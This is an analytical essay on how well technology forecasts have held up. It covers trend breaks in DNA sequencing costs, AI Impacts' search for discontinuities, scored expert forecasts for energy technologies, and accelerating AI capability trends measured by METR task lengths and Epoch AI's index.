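In DNA sequencing, a new approach moved the whole frontier off its trend. The US National Human Genome Research Institute publishes sequencing costs at the centres it funds. The cost of one human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7.1 million in October 2007, a drift of −0.43 a year, slightly faster than Moore's law. Around the start of 2008, the centres switched from the older Sanger method to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel.

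| Date | Old trend extended | Actual cost | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | $4.7 million | $340,000 | 14× |
| January 2012 | $1.2 million | $7,700 | 150× |
| October 2015 | $240,000 | $1,200 | 190× |

Almost the whole gap opened in the first four years, when the new machines brought a single very large improvement. From 2012 to 2015 the logarithm of the cost fell by about 0.48 a year, close to the rate before 2008.

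This case shows the risk of correcting a trend quickly after a break. A forecaster who abandoned the old trend in January 2012 and extrapolated the fall in cost since October 2007 would have predicted that sequencing a genome would cost about $18 in October 2015. The actual cost was nearly 70 times that. Restarting the old trend from the 2012 cost would have given about $1,600.

The error here was in forecasting the frontier, so a forecast could be wrong without predicting which technology would win. The new sequencing machines were already on sale before 2008, and their makers could measure how many fragments they read per run. People who looked only at the cost series could not see the break coming.

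### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

Lithography, fuel cells and DNA sequencing are famous partly because something surprising happened in each. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) searched more broadly for cases in which technological progress jumped far ahead of its trend, to learn how often this happens as a guide to whether AI might do the same.

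AI Impacts' sample of trends was far from random. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change through Facebook, Quora, a cash bounty and image searches for steep graphs, then investigated those for which they could find data. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives, superconductors and chess programs.

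They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

The researchers measured a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it skipped. For example, if a measure stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, they did the same calculation with logarithms. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

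| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
| More than 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the 14 large and robust jumps to ten events, since one event can affect several trends. The events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German long-range Paris Gun, intercontinental missiles and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

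Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large and robust jump, but the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the LessWrong forum, offers a rough check. It counted 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies and assumed that a third of them would meet AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The one-third share is a guess, but the result suggests that searching for jumps may have inflated their frequency about fourfold.

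Many of the changes that people suggested as dramatic failed the test. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, or in image-recognition errors when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest in 2012. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which the researchers use to illustrate their method, was a jump of only 10 to 25 years. An invention can be important, and be remembered as sudden, without departing from the trend that a forecaster would have extended.

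The number of jumps found also depends on the choice of curve. AI Impacts found 17 jumps in the size of British warships when it extended linear or exponential trends, and none when it used a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply. Slow trends are also more likely to yield jumps. European book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press, so a rise of 7% above trend was enough for a ten-year jump. A technology that doubles every two years would need a 32-fold leap, and DNA sequencing would have needed a 71-fold leap at its pre-2008 pace. Sequencing never came close to a ten-year jump from one quarter to the next, although its old trend was wrong by a factor of 150 within about four years. A list of jumps can therefore omit the breaks that cause the largest forecast errors in a fast-moving field.

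Most of the jumps were also in measures that buyers do not directly care about. AI Impacts found 73 of the 88 in sixteen trends for features such as ship size or building height, which one wealthy or ambitious sponsor can push up. It found only two in six trends that came closer to what a product is for. The measures that most trend forecasters use, such as cost per unit, may be smoother than the total of 88 implies.

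For a forecaster, the yearly frequency of jumps matters more than the share of trends that ever jumped. AI Impacts estimates about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or roughly a 2% chance of one in a given trend over a twenty-year forecast. Long early periods with little data lower that average, and the selection of trends raises it. Even with these biases, jumps of this size are far too rare to explain the errors in the cost hindcasts.

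Six of the ten large jumps brought a new kind of technology into the trend: the two cables, the flight, nuclear weapons, the missile and the superconductor. The other four were mainly unusually ambitious projects. But many changes of technology produced no jump in the frontier. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in telecommunications capacity between 1840 and 2015, a period that included telegraph wires, coaxial cable and optical fibre. This is the best support for Ayres's idea that a frontier can keep advancing at the same pace as one technology replaces another.

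The rate changed more often. After the printing press, the doubling time for books fell from 104 years to 43, which raises the drift by about 0.01 a year. The maximum temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year at first and later by 5.7 degrees a year. For DNA sequencing, the drift changed by more than 1 a year, though only for about four years. These shifts differ in size by a factor of over a hundred, so no single value of s, the typical size of a shift in drift, could suit all technologies.

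Some of the jumps were predictable from the rival technology's earlier progress. Grace points out that aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919 but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. When they could, they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped. It jumped again with missiles in 1957, since a rocket has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to cover that distance without power. A forecaster who plotted the range and speed of rockets alongside those of aircraft could have seen the jump coming, though the Atlantic crossing record showed no sign of it.

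## How expert forecasts turned out

For about four decades, experts forecast the end of optical lithography too early. But people tend to write about forecasts that fail memorably, so studies that score large sets of old forecasts are a fairer test of expert judgement. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

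Wise found at best a weak relation between accuracy and general technical expertise, and none between accuracy and expertise in the particular field. Since specialists are usually the first to hear of a rival approach, this suggests that hearing early doesn't improve forecasts much. Predictions of change were about as accurate as predictions that things would stay the same.

### A hundred innovations forecast in 1967

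In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived on time. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (baffling), and about 45 forecasts passed by averaging 2 or lower.

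This was a strict test. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2, meaning it was good and had come true, and the eighth gave it a 3, meaning "not yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. Some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts probably failed because the judges interpreted their vague wording differently.

Even so, they were very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They called a second list of less likely innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities between 17% and 83% (odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1), and infers that they gave everything on the first list more than 83%. At least 83 of the 100 forecasts should then have come true. He also considers a milder reading, in which they gave 90–95% of the forecasts a 65–90% chance each, which would still mean that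 about 60 or more should have come true.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were correct in computing and communication, compared with less than about half in each of the others. He attributes the higher accuracy to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already visible in 1967.

Speed alone could produce this result, although it also seems to support the idea that a field is easier to forecast when it follows one long trajectory. If an application becomes practical once computing is 100 times cheaper, and costs halve every two years, it should arrive about 13 years after 1967. Progress could be 60% slower than expected without delaying it beyond 2000. If an application in a slower field needs a fourfold improvement, and the field improves by about 5% a year, it should arrive around 1995, but it misses the 2000 deadline if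 progress is only 20% slower than expected. Forecasts with a fixed deadline are therefore easier to get right in a fast field, whatever the number of competing approaches.

Kahn and Wiener's wording may also have affected the accuracy of their forecasts. Their best-rated forecast, inexpensive high-capacity communication "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", described a function and suggested several ways to provide it, so it would have been right whichever approach won. One of the four worst-rated forecasts, the use of nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power generation, relied on one unusual method for jobs that other methods already did. However, direct satellite broadcasting to homes also named its method, and it was among the four best-rated forecasts.

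### What the larger scorings measured

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. Expert panels produced the largest number of forecasts that eventually came true, so they conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, as in Albright's scoring, but the researchers could not tell why from their data.

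A follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), extended the work to population, economics, energy and the environment. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all with horizons of at least ten years. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, or within three years for a ten-year forecast.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
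|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert panels | 61 | 16% |

The large apparent gap between trend and expert forecasts depends on very few documents. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study. Some of its forecasts were for things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for infantry (the bazooka dated from 1942). The trend forecasts include 28 from a NASA report, 68% of which succeeded, and 40 about urban population. Without the NASA report, the success rate for trends falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

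Success rates in Mullins's sample were similar at all horizons, at 34% for ten years, 33% for eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond that. The permitted error grew with the horizon, so a thirty-year forecast could be nine years off and still succeed. Similar success rates therefore imply that errors in dates grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

Mullins recorded each forecast's method, horizon, subject area, type of publication, place of origin and the region it concerned, but not the number of competing approaches. Wise, Albright, and Fye and colleagues also report no finding on that number. A researcher could add it for the 128 technology forecasts that Mullins checked, but it would take some historical work to count the approaches people knew about when they made each forecast.

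### Energy costs: experts against models

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists other reasons old forecasts are hard to score: imprecise wording, missing data on what happened, and forecasters who rarely stated how confident they were. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting numerical forecasts from specialists, avoids much of this. The specialists typically give a central estimate and a range, so anyone who later knows the actual cost can check both.

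Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law. They used various past years as starting points and checked both sets of forecasts against costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. For 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

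Nearly all the expert and model-based forecasts underestimated progress, whereas Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts had shown little bias. Meng and colleagues attribute the underestimate to structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If they are right, demand for clean energy caused the break in the trend, and no new paradigm was needed.

Six energy technologies provide less evidence than six independent cases would, because policies and fuel prices affect all of them and Meng and colleagues compared every forecast with costs in the same year. If the errors for any two technologies had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the six would provide about as much evidence about the average bias as 1.7 independent ones. Co-author Anadon makes a similar point and calls for more research in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate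 the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre involved in the work. Way helped to develop the type of model that did best, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful. But *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

Wind power is a good test of whether rival approaches cause forecasting errors, because nearly all wind farms use the same basic design, a three-bladed turbine on a horizontal axis. Researchers surveyed wind experts in 2015 and again in 2020. According to *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* (2021), costs fell far more between the surveys than the experts had predicted in 2015. The experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs to fall by another 37–49% by 2050, to half the 2050 level predicted in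 the first survey.

These figures imply that experts made a very large error in a field with a single dominant design. The second group expected the 2050 cost to be 51–63% of the 2020 cost. If that was half of what the first group, surveyed in 2015, had expected, then the first group's forecast for 2050 was roughly 100–125% of the 2020 cost. Wind power in 2020 was therefore already about as cheap as the first group had expected it to be in 2050, or cheaper.

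### Twenty-six kinds of solar cell

Solar cells had many competing designs. In 2007, Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 specialists about 26 kinds of cell for *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008). These included crystalline silicon, which dominated the market, and thin films of other materials, such as cadmium telluride (CdTe) and a copper-indium-gallium compound (CIGS). They also included concentrators, which focus sunlight on small cells; organic and dye-based "excitonic" cells; and several early-stage ideas for very efficient cells.

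For each kind, the experts gave the probability that modules would cost no more than $1.20 per peak watt (one watt of output in full sunshine), and the probability that they would cost no more than $0.30, by 2030 and by 2050. At the time, modules cost about $3.50 per peak watt in bulk. Curtright and colleagues had first proposed only the $0.30 target, roughly the price solar power would need to reach to compete in supplying bulk electricity. They added the $1.20 target after the first respondents told them that $0.30 was "way too low".

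The experts were right that the cheapest module of any kind would reach $1.20 per peak watt by 2030. All of them gave this at least a 70% chance, and most were certain. Prices fell that far in less than a decade. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* gives a factory price of $0.68, in 2015 dollars, for crystalline silicon modules. The experts did much worse on $0.30. Only 7 of the 18 gave it a better than even chance by 2030, and only 10 did for 2050. In 2025 Chinese factories were selling ordinary silicon modules for roughly $0.10, or about $0.065 in 2007 dollars.

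Fourteen of the experts also estimated 2030 prices in detail for the technologies they knew best, under four scenarios for research funding and deployment. The table shows the highest and lowest estimates across all experts and scenarios.

| Type of cell | Highest best estimate | Lowest best estimate | Lowest price anyone thought possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystalline silicon | $2.00 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
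| CdTe and CIGS thin films | $1.20 | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Concentrators | $1.80 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Excitonic | $3.50 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Novel, high-efficiency | $2.50 | $0.40 | $0.10 |

No expert's best estimate for crystalline silicon was below $0.60, while the most optimistic experts went lower for every other type. Yet crystalline silicon still makes up well over 90% of modules made today, and its price fell below what its own specialists had thought possible. The ranking is rough because only three to six experts assessed most groups of cells, but the pattern resembles lithography, where experts underestimated the established paradigm.

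The experts were most confident about CdTe. Eight of them were virtually certain that it would reach $1.20 by 2030, and every expert gave it at least an even chance of doing so by 2050, which was true of only one other cell type, CIGS. They were right about the cost. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* reports a learning rate (the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production) of 30% for thin films from 2006 to 2020, close to the 32% for crystalline silicon. But factories made only 6.1 gigawatts of CdTe modules in 2020, a few per cent of world production. Silicon had become cheap too, so a forecaster who correctly predicted cheap CdTe and concluded that it would take over the market would have been wrong.

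Curtright and colleagues did not ask which cell would dominate, and several of their experts warned against using the results to pick winners. The specialists did not favour the cells they worked on, either. This is reassuring, since specialists can favour their own technologies. According to *Past speculations of the future*, a review of how people forecast health technologies, a study by Tichy of German and Austrian surveys from the 1990s found that experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who claimed less knowledge.

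The experts may have had trouble combining the chances of many rival technologies. If 26 kinds of cell each had an independent 10% chance of reaching $0.30, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. Curtright and colleagues say the probabilities for "any technology" were higher because most experts had given at least one of the 26 a fairly high probability. That suggests the experts mostly used the probability for their favourite and added little for the rest. This would be reasonable if they expected all the cells to succeed or fail together, and shared causes did matter a lot. But if they neglected the other chances, they would tend to underestimate how well the best technology will do in any field with many rivals.

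Curtright and colleagues also misread the trend. Solar prices had stopped falling as expected during the previous decade, even though capacity had grown nearly tenfold. They mentioned that a silicon shortage might be responsible, but also that the industry might be maturing and learning more slowly. They concluded that prices below $1 would probably require a new class of devices. Silicon then improved faster than its long-run learning rate of about 25%, apparently in part because the shortage ended. A temporary deviation can look like a structural break, and forecasters who allow for new paradigms have more reason to mistake one for the other.

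Extending the long-run price curve would not have been enough either. *Re-assessment of net energy production* used forty years of price history and the capacity that forecasters then expected for 2040 to project module prices of $0.59 to $0.76 for that year. Factories were already charging $0.68.

The experts understood better than Curtright and colleagues what would lower prices. For most types of cell, a majority thought that ten times more deployment would reduce the price more than ten times more research funding. Curtright and colleagues nevertheless advised governments to be cautious about large deployment subsidies, partly because research was much cheaper, and thought that solar power might have difficulty competing in bulk electricity for forty years. The experts' forecasts depended on policy, and they are hard to score because no government followed any of the four scenarios exactly.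 The same problem affects the forecasts in *The Future Prospect of PV and CSP Solar Technologies* (Bosetti, Catenacci and colleagues, 2012), which asked sixteen European experts how research spending would change the cost of solar cells and of plants that concentrate the sun's heat.

### Two rival electrolysers

Experts do not always make optimistic forecasts for emerging technologies. *Water electrolysis*, a review of methods for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, reports a survey by Bertuccioli and others of 22 people from industry and universities. The survey covered alkaline electrolysers, which are mature, and proton-exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which are newer.

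| Type | Cost in 2015, per kilowatt | Forecast for 2030 | Range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkaline | $1,100 | $700 | $450–950 |
| PEM | $1,900 | $900 | $300–1,500 |

The experts expected PEM costs to fall by about 5% a year and alkaline costs by about 3%, which would still leave PEM more expensive in 2030. They were much less sure about PEM, and their range for it contains the whole alkaline range. If both are 90% ranges from independent normal distributions, PEM has about a 31% chance of being cheaper in 2030. Under the same assumptions, the expected cost of the cheaper type is about $620, which is below the central forecast for either. The $620 figure is the right one for forecasting the cost of the cheapest electrolyser, while the 31% matters more for choosing between factories.

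Models have no clear advantage over experts here. The two types of technology share some components and experience, and Atouife and Jenkins found that a model's forecast depends heavily on how much they share. The experts' ranges can be checked in 2030.

### Overconfidence and attempts to reduce it

Experts' ranges miss the outcome too often because the ranges are too narrow and because experts share biases, as they did about wind and solar costs. The two problems need different remedies. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% range that is half as wide as it should be contains the outcome 59% of the time. If the central forecast is also off by one standard deviation, the narrow range contains the outcome about 40% of the time, and doubling its width raises that to only 74%.

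According to an article in the magazine Resources, some experts' 90% ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time, while others' ranges are about right. The article recommends combining experts' whole probability ranges instead of their central estimates, and giving more weight to experts who have done well before. Weighting them this way requires testing them on questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. It should help correct ranges that are too narrow, but it cannot do much about a surprise that every expert missed.

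A comparison of 19 expert elicitations on energy, with 215 experts in total, found that experts gave wider ranges in person than by mail or online. In experiments with general knowledge questions, asking people to imagine a bet or to think of reasons they might be wrong did little to reduce overconfidence. Automatically widening their ranges and then asking them to reconsider worked better.

A more ambitious method also tries to address the shared bias. It is based on the idea that technical experts know their technology well but know much less about what shapes its use. In the solar elicitation, for example, many of the specialists did not know the term "capacity factor", the share of its maximum output that a power plant delivers over a year. Over several rounds, the method combines the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand public policy and how technologies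 spread. Technical experts can then revise their forecasts to account for, say, a subsidy that might multiply production.

So far the evidence for this method comes from a pilot study, in which forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. Wider ranges would have contained more of the outcomes in the energy elicitations, so this is a change in the right direction. But the pilot does not show that the briefings made the forecasts more accurate. Any instruction to be less certain could have widened the ranges, and a range can become too wide to be useful. A proper test would compare both groups' forecasts with the actual costs some years later and check whether the briefings moved central estimates toward those costs.

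A different approach is to ask experts about a technology's design and leave the cost forecast to a model. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and others published in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component's design is and how much producers have to customise it for each site. The method then assigns the component a range of learning rates that similar technologies have achieved. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar cells, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

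This method is a promising way to forecast a new rival because it works before the rival has a cost record of its own. It also fits Basnet and Magee's finding that products with weaker interactions between their parts improve faster. But the test was fairly easy, because it covered only three technologies and any expert rating a solar module in 2024 already knew that solar modules had become cheap. The method gives a cost for each level of production, so a forecaster still has to predict how much of each technology people will buy, which was the main thing the experts missed in solar power.

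## AI performance trends before and after new training methods

Forecasts of wind costs were badly wrong even though nearly every wind farm used the same design. One approach also dominates AI, where the rate of progress has changed at least twice since 2010. In 2012, a rival approach displaced the leading methods of image recognition. In 2024, AI companies kept their existing approach but added a new training method, and the rate of progress changed again. This suggests that a trend can break even when no rival displaces the leading approach.

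### One approach or several?

For most of its history, AI research had several approaches. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) describes the symbolic methods of the 1950s, which wrote reasoning down as logical rules, and the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored the knowledge of human specialists. In the 2010s, deep learning overtook these approaches. A deep learning system is a network of many layers of artificial neurons that learns patterns from large amounts of data.

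Klinger and colleagues applied a topic model, which infers a paper's subjects from its words, to a large online archive of AI papers to find out whether research had narrowed. By their measures, the variety of subjects had stopped growing. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of subjects than academic papers but had more influence, and company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

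This is only indirect evidence about the number of approaches. The subjects include applications such as health and the ethics of AI, so the literature could stay varied even if everyone used the same technique. A measure based on papers also does not show where the money goes.

Klinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect narrowing. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers work on the dominant technology even when society would gain from continued work on an alternative, much as Dasgupta and Maskin's rival teams choose projects that are too similar. Hardware matters too. Many key ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they worked at scale only after engineers developed fast graphics processors for video games. A forecaster who followed only AI research would have had trouble predicting when this old rival approach would succeed.

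Today's leading AI systems are very similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 13 reasoning models that set a record on its capabilities index between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. All 13 are large language models, which are deep learning systems trained mainly on text. However, the index covers only large language models, so it could not include a competing system of a very different kind.

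Some prominent researchers are pursuing alternatives to language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on learning by trial and error instead of from human text. Both plans still use neural networks, so they compete with language models but perhaps not with deep learning. Researchers disagree about whether AI needs such an alternative to advance much further.

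### Image recognition in 2012

The ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, won with 15.3%. Earlier winners had relied on visual features that people designed, whereas AlexNet learned its own.

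Extending the 2010–2011 trend in the ImageNet contest gives an error rate of 23.6% for 2012 and 18.1% for 2015. The 2015 winner achieved 3.6%, about a fifth of the projected rate. Two contests are very weak evidence of a trend, but the error rate fell by about 9% from 2010 to 2011, before AlexNet, and by nearly 40% a year from 2012 to 2015.

By AI Impacts' measure, the 2012 result was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, short of the ten-year threshold for a jump. As in DNA sequencing, most of the forecast error came from the faster progress that followed.

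### Reasoning models

Language models first learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Until 2024, companies improved them largely by scaling up this training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, usually ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models also work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computation per question.

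Reasoning models start from an ordinary language model, so the new training method benefits from improvements to the old one. It is more like the better lenses and resists that kept optical lithography going than the X-ray machines that were meant to replace optical lithography. In Dosi and Nelson's terms, the progress since 2024 is arguably "normal".

### How METR measures task length

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress mainly by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a later version with 228 tasks.

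1. METR writes self-contained software tasks that a program can score, such as training a classifier.
2. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in all. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve for the system's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

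log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The system has a 50% chance of success when t = 2^(α/β). METR calls this length the 50% "time horizon", but it is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast, so "task length" is a clearer name.

If β = 0.7 (an invented value) and a model completes half of two-hour tasks, it completes about a third of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about half an hour. Task length measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI system works on it. METR's guide to the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

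Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives their estimates of the doubling time as 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%. In the table, the figure for GPT-4 comes from Nguyen and Fithian, and the others come from the newsletter *Understanding AI*.

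| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 194 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 107 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 91 days |

Doubling times calculated from two models are very noisy, but estimates that use more models also show a speed-up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

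The latest figures come from METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which uses a new set of tasks, some much longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original pace. The drift has therefore risen from about 1.2 to 2.3 a year, one of the largest shifts in any technology so far, alongside DNA sequencing.

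### How certain are the task lengths?

Estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those timings could make the lengths too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error that multiplies every length equally shifts the whole trend without changing the doubling time.

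An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, and METR warns that it could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 because most of its longer tasks have no human timings. At a doubling time of 135 days, task length doubles 2.7 times in a year. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two relative to the short ones, the true figure would be 1.7 doublings, or one every 215 days, and the acceleration would disappear. This is probably the most important weakness in the measure, because the newest tasks are longer still.

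Nguyen and Fithian point out that, for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's published trend. The trend therefore seems to be a good record of progress on these tasks, even if its values in hours are hard to interpret.

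### Epoch AI's index

No single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can track AI for long, because models soon answer nearly all of it correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing people who have taken different exams. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the version for a related index of mathematics is

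P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best explain all the results together. A model from 2023 that took only easy tests can then be compared with a model from 2026 that took only hard ones, as long as enough other models link the two sets. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

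The frontier among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The frontier among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the two fitted lines are 4.7 points apart, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

Epoch AI fitted a trend with a single change of pace to earlier data and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Using the same method, it found a 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths in October 2024.

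The April 2024 date is compatible with a real change in September, when the first reasoning model came out, so it doesn't necessarily mean that something else caused the change. The earlier date may result from fitting a line that can bend but not jump. If a trend of 6.4 points a year jumps by 4.7 points and then rises by 14.2 points a year, the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one about seven months before the jump. A single bend would tend to fall somewhere in those months.

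### Extending the trend from mid-2024

On 20 June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index with 130.0. GPT-4 had scored 126.2 on 14 March 2023, so the frontier had risen by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 a year. Extending this for the 1.97 years to 9 June 2026 gives

130.0 + 3.0 × 1.97 = 135.9

Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. The frontier had gained more than five times as much as the trend implied. Uncertainty about GPT-4's score does not explain the miss, because the 90% interval for that score, 120.8 to 130.1, gives forecasts from 130 to 144.

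A longer record does better, as the table shows. The GPT-3.5 row uses its score of 118.6, from the extended version of the index.

| Start of the record | Points a year | Forecast for June 2026 | When the forecast reaches 162.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.0 | 136 | 2035 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 5.0 | 140 | 2030 |
| Epoch AI's fit from December 2021 | 8 | 146 | 2028 |

All three forecasts are too low, but they differ by ten points, and their date errors range from two to nine years. A forecaster in 2024 could not have made exactly this calculation, because Epoch AI had not yet built the index and GPT-5, which helps define the scale, did not exist.

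The forecast error is smaller on METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Starting from GPT-4's 4 minutes and doubling every 212 days, task length should have reached 2.1 hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of 5.6, and the trend would have reached 12 hours about 17 months later. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is 2.5 times the forecast. The 212-day figure also makes the error look smaller, because Kwa and colleagues included models from early 2025 when they estimated it.

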